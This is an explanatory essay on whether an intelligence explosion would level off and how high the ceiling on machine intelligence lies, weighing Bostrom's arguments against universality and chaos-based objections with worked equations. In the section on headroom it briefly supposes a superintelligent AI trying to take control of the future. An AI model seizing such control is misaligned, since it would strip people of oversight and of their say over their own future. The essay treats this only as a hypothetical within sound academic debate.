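# Whether an intelligence explosion would level off, and how far above human intelligence

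## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean for it to level off

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

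The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on repeated improvement, because a single machine that outdid its designers would be only one large advance. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the first system has to build a second, the second a third, and each has to be better than the last at AI research. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, for cases where humans still do almost all the work as well as for full automation, and for loops that fizzle out as well as loops that explode. By that definition, weak forms of it already exist. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices (the basic operation of neural networks) and help write the code for new AI systems.

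The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the idea, meaning a point past which existing models of the world stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once a greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on ever shorter time scales. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

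Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, for a point where a curve reaches infinity in finite time, and the two senses are easy to confuse. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines an intelligence explosion as intelligence rising rapidly to far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. An explosion could therefore happen without a singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom chooses not to use the word "singularity" at the start of his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

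Good's argument gives a reason to expect the rise to start and build on itself, but not to expect it to go on forever. Very few people who study the subject think it would.

### Two curves that look alike at first

Let A stand for some measure of an AI system's capability. In the simplest feedback loop, capability grows in proportion to its current level:

dA/dt = kA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The result is exponential growth: A doubles, and then doubles again in the same length of time, without end. Animal populations grow this way while food and space are plentiful. Eventually they crowd each other, and a second term starts to matter:

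dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is the logistic equation, and K is the level A cannot pass. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − A/K). This rate is 99% of k when A is at 1% of K, half of k when A is halfway to K, and zero when A reaches K. Ord uses the standard term from feedback systems and says that A *saturates* as it nears such a level. The level itself is the *ceiling*, meaning the best possible performance on a task, or the highest reachable intelligence, under stated limits.

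Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is set so that capability doubles every year at first. The table compares growth with no ceiling, a ceiling of a million, and a ceiling of a thousand.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000,000 | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
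| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

For the first five years, the three columns stay within about 3% of each other. Measurements of AI capability are much less precise than that, so a record of steady exponential growth is almost no evidence about whether a ceiling exists or where it lies. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as physics or tasks where the best possible performance is known.

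The table also shows that the height of a ceiling has little effect on when growth flattens. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the halfway point by ten years, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Two people who closely agree on when an intelligence explosion would level off could therefore still differ by a factor of a thousand on the level it would reach.

Progress can keep slowing down without ever levelling off. In the equation dA/dt = 1/A, for example, every gain makes the next one harder. Starting from 1, A reaches 3 after four years, 5 after twelve and 11 after sixty. These are severe diminishing returns (each further unit of input yields less improvement than the one before), but A eventually passes any given level. Ord makes the same point about the models that economists have adapted to AI research: the diminishing returns in them cannot by themselves stop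 growth. He regards this as a by-product of the simple equations those models use. More flexible equations level off easily. Still, evidence that progress in AI is getting harder is not enough to show that there is a ceiling.

### Why a model with a singularity is not a forecast of infinity

In some models of recursive self-improvement, capability grows faster than any exponential. If doubling a system's capability more than doubles the rate at which it improves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if capability A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, so A approaches infinity as that unit ends.

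Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes the infinity in such models will actually arrive. Modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, partly because A may have an upper limit. Ord reports that even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely. Kurzweil found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Ord compares the situation with physics, where an infinity in the equations often helps show where the model must break down and something it leaves out must take over.

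A modeller claims only that the equation fits for a while, but A may grow a great deal in that time. In the example above, A climbs from 100 to 1,000 in the last hundredth of the time before it becomes infinite. If the ceiling were 100,000, the model could be badly wrong about the final instant and still roughly right about nearly everything up to 1,000. Hutter reasons similarly about hardware. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but present computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching them would still transform the world. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if infinite intelligence is impossible, and the disagreement is about the level at which growth would slow.

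### Three questions that people often run together

Is there a ceiling on intelligence? If so, how far above human intelligence is it, and would an intelligence explosion reach it or stop short? Any one of these questions could have a surprising answer even if the others don't.

Hutter's work shows how much the first two can differ. He formally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scores every possible agent between zero and one. The most intelligent agent under this definition, called AIXI, could not run on any real computer, but real systems could approach it. Intelligence on this measure therefore has an upper bound, though this is less informative than it seems because any score that runs from zero to one has a maximum. Hutter doesn't know where humans fall on the scale. He doubts that they are already close to the top, but says he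 cannot rule it out. He also points out that among agents near the top, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them wins.

The third question gets the least attention. Ord notes that an explosion might end long before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, for example at the limits of silicon chips or of the available training data, though discussions sometimes tacitly assume otherwise. He also distinguishes two ways growth could slow. A system may run out of room for improvement because it is nearly perfect, or it may be held back by its own growing size and complexity. In the second case, growth could stop well before the system was optimal in any sense.

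Vinge imagined a failure of this kind in 1993. He wrote that if the human brain was far more powerful than most of his contemporaries supposed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work it required. The world would have very powerful machines but no runaway. Progress would stop short of the ultimate ceiling, which could still be far above human intelligence.

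### Headroom, and three games

The second question is about *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. Headroom differs from task to task, as AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates with three games.

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and no machine, however intelligent, can do better against a competent opponent. Hutter had used the same game a decade earlier to make the stronger point that there could be no intelligence explosion in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, no matter how fast the computers became.

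In chess the ceiling is well above the best humans. The strongest programs have played better than the strongest people since 1997. In principle, a player could play optimally by searching every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter observes that no feasible computer could do this, so chess in effect has two ceilings, one for a player with unlimited computation and a lower one for any player running on real hardware. A ceiling therefore means little unless the limits that go with it are stated.

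Pinball has little headroom for the opposite reason to tic-tac-toe. The ball's motion is chaotic, which means that it follows fixed laws but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. After more than a few bounces, nobody can plan the next shot, and a superintelligent player could foresee where the ball comes back no better than a human could. To score higher, it would need faster reactions or a way of keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. A low limit on prediction therefore need not mean an equally low limit on the score.

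Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who carried out the AI Impacts investigation into chaos, argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that a task can leave little headroom above humans either because it is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They have no doubt that many other tasks leave ample room. How far intelligence could rise therefore depends a great deal on whether the tasks that matter most are more like chess or more like pinball. According to AI Impacts, this would matter if a superintelligent AI tried to take control of the future. Humans might be at only a modest disadvantage if they were already near the ceiling on many important skills, but at a serious one if they were far below it.

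The room for improvement in skill does not include speed, which can keep growing after skill has stopped. Vinge called a mind that is human in kind but runs much faster "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that speed alone could produce the stronger kind of superiority. A dog's mind, run for a thousand years, might still produce no human insight. Hutter adds that if intelligence has an upper bound, minds that have reached it can differ only in their speed and in the information available to them. A society of such minds might keep changing very quickly by human standards even though its intelligence had levelled off.

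### The main positions

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, argues that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally better than humans at predicting and planning, because of chaos and the explosive number of possible futures. Bostrom expects the ceiling to be far above the human level. Hutter holds that intelligence has an upper bound on his measure. He leaves open where humans fall on it, but sees no good argument that they are near the top. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

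None of the four argues that intelligence can grow without limit. Guinn and Bostrom disagree most, partly because they define intelligence differently. Guinn measures it by how well an agent can predict the future and act on those predictions, which makes chaos an obstacle to intelligence itself. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and many of those fields, such as mathematics, do not require forecasting a chaotic system.

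## Bostrom's case that the ceiling lies far above human intelligence

Bostrom makes most of his case in the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he claims that the potential for intelligence is "vastly greater" in a machine than in a biological brain. The part about evolution comes a few pages earlier. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes apart into four:

1. Biology limits the brain. Its signals are slow, a skull holds only so many neurons, working memory is tiny, and neurons are unreliable and wear out.
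2. Machines can exceed every one of these limits, some of them by enormous factors.
3. Engineers can copy, edit and pool software minds, which nobody can do with brains.
4. Evolution had no reason to stop near the best possible mind. Humans are therefore more likely to be near the minimum needed to build a civilisation.

Most of this is about hardware and software. It supports a high ceiling only if faster, larger and more easily copied machinery also makes a mind more intelligent, and most of the critics dispute that step. In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom starts from the conclusion. He imagines a world where machines do every practical job better than people, and asks what would then give human lives a purpose.

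### Brains and chips

Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list in full. These are his main figures for hardware, as of 2014:

| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate of one component | about 200 pulses per second | about 2 billion cycles per second |
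| Signal speed | at most 120 m/s | up to 300,000,000 m/s |
| Largest size that allows a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 m³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ |
| Number of components | just under 100 billion neurons | no limit short of physics |
| Working memory | four or five items | larger, but he gives no figure |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | about a hundred times that in a cheap smartphone |

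The sizes follow from the signal speeds. A signal that must cross the machine and return within 10 milliseconds has 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres per second it covers 60 centimetres in that time, and a sphere that wide has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's electronic machine would be a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet, which implies signals at roughly 70% of the speed of light.

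A machine's advantage in thinking speed would be well below the ten-million-fold gap in component speed, because a chip's clock cycle and a neuron's pulse do different amounts of work. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the one-nanosecond cycle of a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI systems) is too short for any useful computation. On Nvidia's A100, an access to the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles, and an access to the next level takes 200 to 350. Even 350 cycles is about 14,000 times shorter than the 5 milliseconds between a neuron's fastest pulses, but a large neural network has to perform a great many such steps, one after another, before it produces anything.

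Bostrom's underlying point still holds. A brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps in a second, so to do anything that quickly it has to do many things at once. Many useful algorithms don't divide into parts that can run at the same time.

The brain looks slower still in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), which puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather about a billion. Bostrom had made a similar observation when he explained why he expected little from brain implants. He argued that the brain is limited by how quickly it can make sense of data, so supplying more would not help. Neuroscientists have not explained the gap between what the senses take in and what behaviour puts out. A machine could avoid any part of it that comes from the way evolution happened to wire the brain, but would still face any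 part that comes from the difficulty of working out what matters.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The physical world would seem almost frozen to it, so Bostrom expects it to prefer working with digital objects. Thinking faster would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

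A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times as many people. If one birth in ten billion produces a genius of Newton's calibre, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive there at once. Software makes it much easier to add minds, because a copy of a trained program has everything the original knew, while a child has to start from nothing. Every hour, a billion copies could pool what each had learned. Identical copies with a common goal would also avoid much of the rivalry and concealment that slow human organisations. Bostrom cautions that pooling requires a common format for memories, which the first software emulations of human brains would lack because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

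However, adding more minds does not reliably produce greater intelligence. Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of people who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. Ant colonies seem cleverer than ants, but he doubts that anyone can say how far that scales. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who thought ten times as fast would find it in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

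A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This form matters most for the height of the ceiling, because it could solve problems that the other two forms could not solve without first improving themselves. Bostrom admits that the idea is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the human range, so he compares humans with less intelligent animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees don't acquire human abilities even with intensive training. Intelligence must therefore depend on how a brain is wired as well as how much computing power it has.

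He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. They lack this talent because they lack one specialised piece of neural machinery, and there may be other talents for which no human has the machinery. People see effortlessly because a large part of the brain is devoted to vision. A machine with similarly dedicated circuits for engineering or business strategy would have a big advantage over people who have to reason slowly through such problems.

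These analogies give a reason to expect room above the human level, but they don't show how much. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, say that speed superintelligence corresponds to a processor's clock rate and collective superintelligence to massive parallelism, but they find quality superintelligence "not well defined". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is the neglected question of what intelligence is, and Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom can argue that the ceiling is far above humans in some important sense but has no scale for saying how far.

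### The evolutionary argument

Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that intelligence rose over many generations in the human lineage, and that the first species clever enough to develop technology did so. Technology then advanced much faster than evolution could improve the brain. If so, humans should be just above the threshold for civilisation, wherever the maximum possible intelligence lies.

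The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). One obstacle he considers is that humans might already be at or near an upper limit of intelligence. He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think human cognition is close to that limit. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived near the top. Hutter reaches the same conclusion by extrapolating from animals. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees nothing to suggest that the sequence has to end with people.

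Bostrom thinks human intelligence could rise even without changing the basic design of the brain. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, which together may account for a significant part of the differences in intelligence between people. A person with none of them might be exceptionally intelligent. If he is right, even the cleverest people who have ever lived were below the human ceiling. However, he expects biological methods of this kind to produce only weak forms of superintelligence.

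Constraints that have little to do with intelligence also limited the evolution of the human brain. A larger brain takes longer to develop, uses more food and has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. These constraints could have stopped the brain's growth long before extra intelligence stopped being useful.

The argument's weakness is that it places humans near a minimum but doesn't show how far away the maximum is. Sometimes the two coincide, as in tic-tac-toe, where the least skill that guarantees a draw is also the best possible. This seems unlikely for intelligence in general, but people who think humans have crossed a threshold of universality believe something close to it.

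### What physics allows

Physics sets a ceiling on computation, and it is possible to compare the brain with it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information has a minimum energy cost:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith (2020) applied the same principle when he investigated, for the funder Open Philanthropy, how much computing power would be enough to match the brain.

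Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. If each operation in a digital machine erases a thousand bits, 20 watts would power about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly 700 to 7,000 times the brain's rate. That leaves a lot of room above the brain, though much less than comparing neurons with chips might suggest.

Present chips are less energy-efficient than the brain. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and draws about 700 watts, so it needs 35 times the brain's power to match the lowest estimate of the brain's computing speed. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems would be much more energy-efficient than humans, if at all. Landauer's limit would allow such efficiency, but engineers would have to make chips more than 200,000 times as efficient as the H100 to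 get there.

A machine, however, can use more than 20 watts. A large power station supplies about a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains. At Landauer's limit, and with the same thousand bits per operation, a gigawatt would support as much computation as tens or hundreds of billions of brains. Machines could in principle exceed even this, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and engineers might build circuits that erase very little.

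The speed of light imposes a trade-off between a mind's size and its speed. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross Bostrom's dwarf-planet machine and return, which is tolerable for a mind that thinks at human speed. For a mind running a million times faster, the same delay would feel like nearly three hours. To keep the delay at a subjective 10 milliseconds, that mind would have to fit inside a sphere 1.5 metres across. Physics may permit a planet-sized mind and a million-fold faster one, but a single mind could not be both without long delays, by its own sense of time, in communication between its parts. Because of such delays, Bostrom expects very fast minds that work together to move into the same building.

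The third limit concerns memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the most information that any region can hold, given its radius R and the energy E inside it:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Bostrom quotes an estimate of 10⁹ bits for human memory. Only black holes are thought to reach the bound, and no known technology could come near it. The bound shows that memory is finite but is otherwise almost useless as a guide to how intelligent a machine could be.

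### From more computation to more intelligence

Physics therefore allows far more computation than a brain performs. Hutter explains why this alone does not show that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. If the computer running a simulated world of intelligent inhabitants doubled in speed, the inhabitants and their surroundings would speed up together. The inhabitants would notice nothing, and an outside observer would see the same conversations and mistakes in half the time. Using the extra computing power to simulate more inhabitants would not make any individual more intelligent either.

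The result changes if the inhabitants speed up but their world does not. They then have more time to think about each thing they observe, and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects that this improvement also has a limit, because there may be only so much to work out from a fixed amount of information. He also notes that many AI algorithms keep improving with more computation in simple, well-defined settings such as search, but level off below the best possible result on messier learning problems. He concludes that no clear boundary separates speed from intelligence. The intelligence gained from a given amount of computation depends on the algorithm.

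An enormous advantage in hardware could produce either an enormous or a rather modest advantage in thought, as working memory illustrates. Bostrom thinks a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work through slowly. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* suggested that human working memory is small because the brain has to match the items in it against each other. If the brain compares every pair, the work grows with the square of the number of items, and a ten-million-fold increase in computation would expand a five-item memory to about 16,000 items. If it instead tries every possible ordering, the work grows much faster, because five items have 120 orderings and nine have 362,880. The same increase in computation would then expand the memory to only twelve items. This is speculation about how the brain works.

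Benthall argues that prediction in particular offers little to a machine that tries to think its way to greater intelligence. He models a predictor as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Such a reasoner can improve in four respects:

- It can calculate the revision more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
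- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better priors, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It can obtain better data, but for that it has to go out and interact with the world.

Someone who has watched a biased coin land heads 70% of the time can do no better than to call heads on every toss, which will be right 70% of the time. A superintelligence with the same information would do no better. Benthall infers that a machine could not become vastly more intelligent by rewriting its own code, and that data and hardware would limit it.

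His bounds are real, but he does not show that humans are anywhere near them. Perfect Bayesian reasoning over a rich set of hypotheses would take more computation than any machine has, which leaves a lot of room for improvement below perfect accuracy. People also differ widely in what they can extract from the same data. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to discover that the planets' orbits are elliptical, which Brahe himself had not seen. Machines also need not be limited to the information people have, and Bostrom lists among their advantages that they could be connected to millions of extra sensors.

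So the step from computation to intelligence fails completely for the coin, but it holds for tasks where a long search or better use of existing evidence would improve the answer. Most of mathematics and engineering seems to be of that kind.

### The universality objection

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman question whether there is a higher kind of intelligence for machines to reach. They compare intelligence to general-purpose computing. Very simple computing devices differ in which problems they can solve at all. Past a certain threshold, a device becomes *universal*, meaning it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. After that, it is limited by the total resources of the system rather than the sophistication of any single part.

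They think humans passed a similar threshold when they acquired language. By their figures, the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution and the distances people can measure in space have grown a trillion-fold, though human brains are much the same as those of hunter-gatherers. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was cleverer. If that is right, the jump from chimpanzees to humans happened once, and there need not be another like it from humans to machines.

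The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that humans could in principle explain anything that any mind, including a superintelligence, could explain. Another mind might be faster or remember more, but he thinks people can make up those differences with computers.

Much of this is compatible with what Bostrom says. He separates a mind's *direct reach*, what it can do as it is, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it could do after building better minds. If humans can eventually create a superintelligence, they have the same indirect reach as it does. Deutsch's claim is about what humans could do eventually and with help, while headroom is about what a mind can do by itself in a given time, which universality does not limit. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any computer program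 by hand, but at one step per second, they would need about 30 million years to do what an H100 GPU does in one second.

Universality also doesn't determine which program a computer runs. The same universal laptop can run a good chess program or a bad one. Similarly, a person could follow rules through every step of a proof and still not understand why the theorem is true. A defender of Deutsch can reply that understanding is something people learn, and that they can learn new ways of thinking when the old ones fail. Bostrom suspects that some ways of thinking are too deep or too complicated for present humans to discover or use effectively, and he wonders whether that is why philosophy makes such slow progress. Neither side has a test that would settle the disagreement.

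Barak and Edelman's historical evidence shows that differences between individuals have mattered less than accumulated knowledge, but human brains are all much alike. History contains no mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, so it cannot show that such a mind would add little. The chimpanzee comparison can be read either way. Barak and Edelman attribute most of the difference to the human ability to pass on knowledge, while Bostrom attributes much of it to the brain architecture that makes language possible.

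The two computer scientists expect AI systems to surpass present human performance in many creative and technical fields, including software engineering and parts of scientific discovery, so they do not argue for a low ceiling in every field. They expect people to use these systems as tools. They are most doubtful about gains in long-term strategy, where they think the world is too chaotic for a cleverer planner to predict much further ahead.

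## The argument that chaos keeps any intelligence close to the human level

The computer scientist Curry Guinn turns Barak and Edelman's doubt about long-term planning into a general argument about intelligence. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, he starts from the claim that animals perceive and reason because it helps them survive, mainly by letting them anticipate events and prepare for them. He therefore measures intelligence by how well an agent predicts and acts on its predictions.

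He then argues that much of the world is chaotic. His examples from physics include three bodies orbiting under gravity, double pendulums, flowing fluids and the weather. He adds animal populations, economies and stock markets. In a chaotic system, an exponential improvement in what a forecaster knows about the present buys only a linear improvement in how far ahead the forecaster can see. Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be "minimally, if at all" more capable than people. He doesn't need computers to stop improving for this. He assumes that their power will keep growing exponentially, and argues that most of the growth would be wasted on prediction. (He also argues that planners face too many possible futures to search, which he tests with a chess program.)

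### Lawrence's earlier version

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a similar argument four years earlier in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), a draft response to Bostrom. He compares recursive self-improvement to the history of machine tools. Craftsmen once cut every screw thread by hand, so a nut fitted only its own bolt. Then machines began to make the parts for more precise machines, which made still more precise parts. Each gain in precision was harder than the last, and no mechanical cutting tool can shave off a single atom. Nineteenth-century machinists did not know about atoms, so they had no way to know where the limit was. Someone watching their progress could have predicted a singularity in which machining errors shrank to zero.

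Lawrence suspects that uncertainty sets a limit of this kind on intelligence. Uncertainty builds up quickly when we project a series of measurements forward. Beyond some point the future is "too misty to compute", and more computing power does not help. If intelligence is mostly prediction, there is a limit to how much computation is worth doing.

Guinn worries about imprecise knowledge of the starting state, while Lawrence worries more about the model. Nobody can simulate the world in full, so every forecaster has to simplify it, which introduces more errors. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Lawrence says that reducing this model uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. He also thinks that people became intelligent because they needed to predict one another, and that their intelligence made society more complicated and so harder to predict. If that is right, a world full of very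 intelligent machines might be harder for each of them to predict than the present world is.

Lawrence argues from the same limits on prediction as Guinn but reaches a much milder conclusion. He expects any singularity to level off, though he tends to agree with Bostrom that this would happen far above human intelligence.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster's knowledge of the starting state is off by a small error d. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so after a time t it is about

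d × e^(Lt)

where L is the rate of growth, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. Let D be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast horizon T is the time at which the error reaches D:

d × e^(LT) = D

Dividing by d and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/L) × ln(D/d)

L depends on the system and D on what the forecast is for, so a better forecaster can reduce only d. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of d, each tenfold reduction in d adds the same amount, 2.3/L, to the horizon. This is the linear return on exponential improvement that Guinn describes.

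Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives essentially the same formula for any computable method of prediction, so it applies to cleverer algorithms too. He also argues that no reasoning system can calculate its own horizon for every possible chaotic system. That would require settling questions like whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can settle those. This would limit how certain an agent could be of its horizon, but the agent could still estimate it for a particular system by comparing its old forecasts with what happened.

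The logarithm alone produces diminishing returns but no ceiling. If measurements kept doubling in accuracy every two years, the horizon would keep growing by the same amount every two years. A ceiling appears only if d cannot shrink below some minimum. Heninger and Johnson list several things that keep d above zero: instruments have finite precision, theories may fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, calculations involve rounding, and no system is completely isolated. A more intelligent forecaster could reduce some of these errors, but quantum uncertainty would remain, and in some chaotic systems it grows to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

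### Guinn's worked example

Guinn illustrates the argument with a very simple equation. At each step, square the current value and subtract 1.9:

x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

If x starts at 0.5, the next values are −1.65, 0.82 and −1.22, and the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. Guinn treats x as the position of an object in metres and each step as one second. An error of one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom) in measuring the starting position makes the forecast more than 50% wrong after 49 steps.

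Making the measurement a million times more accurate extends the horizon to only 74 steps. Guinn takes the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, as the smallest distance anyone could ever measure. With an error that small, the horizon is roughly 154 steps, about 3.1 times the original.

These results fit the formula well. A millionfold improvement is six factors of ten and adds 25 steps, so each factor of ten adds about four. That gives a growth rate L of about 0.55, so a small error grows by about 74% per step on average. Going from an ångström to the Planck length takes roughly another 25 factors of ten, which should add a little over a hundred steps, as it did.

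Guinn repeats the experiment with an example of the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity. An error of one ångström gives a prediction horizon of 1,865 seconds, and an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres gives 10,394 seconds. Making the error 10²⁵ times smaller therefore makes the horizon only 5.6 times as long. These figures suggest that a billion times more computing power would give far less than a billion times more foresight.

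### The missing premise

Guinn starts both comparisons with an error of one ångström because, he says, human technology can measure that finely "in certain cases". His conclusion depends heavily on this choice. The table shows the results of the same equation with a starting error of one centimetre.

| Step | True value | Forecast from 0.51 | Error as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
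| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 2% |
| 1 | −1.650 | −1.640 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 4% |
| 3 | −1.223 | −1.277 | 4% |
| 4 | −0.403 | −0.269 | 33% |
| 5 | −1.738 | −1.828 | 5% |
| 6 | 1.119 | 1.440 | 29% |
| 7 | −0.648 | 0.174 | 127% |

The forecast fails at step 7. Someone who went from measuring to the nearest centimetre to measuring to the nearest ångström would be able to forecast seven times as far ahead. That is a larger gain than Guinn found between the ångström and the Planck length, and it requires improving precision by a factor of only 10^8 instead of 10^25.

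Part of the sevenfold gain is luck. Each step multiplies a small error by twice the size of x, so the error shrinks whenever x is close to zero. At step 12 the true value of x is 0.043, so the next step makes a small error about twelve times smaller. Only the ångström forecast lasts long enough to benefit. With the average growth rate, the formula would give horizons of about 7 steps for the centimetre forecast and 40 for the ångström forecast, still nearly a sixfold gain.

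In general, the same improvement in accuracy lengthens the forecast horizon by a larger factor when the forecaster starts with worse information. If the starting error is a tenth of the largest tolerable error, a millionfold gain in accuracy multiplies the horizon by seven. If the starting error is a hundredth of the tolerable error, the same gain multiplies the horizon by four, and if it is a ten-billionth, the horizon grows by only 60%.

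So the formula does not determine how far humans are from the ceiling. Guinn's conclusion also requires that people already know the systems they care about nearly as accurately as physics allows, which he doesn't argue for. This is nearly true of some small objects in laboratories, since microscopes can resolve single atoms. His argument is even stronger there than he claims, because quantum uncertainty would normally limit measurements long before they reached the Planck length, so the room for improvement would be less than threefold. But nobody knows the motion of each parcel of air, the state of each neuron in a brain or the plans of each company in an economy with anything like that accuracy.

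Pinball is a more physical example. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that a player who could place the ball with atomic precision could predict its position to within a centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces, however intelligent the player and however good the simulation. This implies that the error grows roughly fivefold at each bounce. A player who placed the ball to the nearest millimetre could predict its position that accurately for only one or two bounces. The physical limit is therefore about eight times as many bounces as this player could predict.

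The extra foresight may not help. If the ball bounces 20 times before it returns, a player who can foresee 11 bounces is no better off than one who can foresee a single bounce. Guinn's conclusion could be right for tasks like this, where the outcome lies beyond what even the better player can foresee, although the gain in foresight is proportionally large. To show this, he would have to compare the horizon with the length of each task.

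How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted also depends on how fast errors grow. The solar system is chaotic, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years, so their orbits are almost perfectly predictable on any human timescale.

### Why the limit need not be near humans

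Sotala sees no reason why the limits on prediction should be particularly close to the human level. Besides the limits that skull size and food supply place on the brain, he mentions that wiring takes up a growing share of it as neurons are added. It would be a coincidence if greater intelligence stopped bringing gains at the same point where such constraints stopped the brain's growth.

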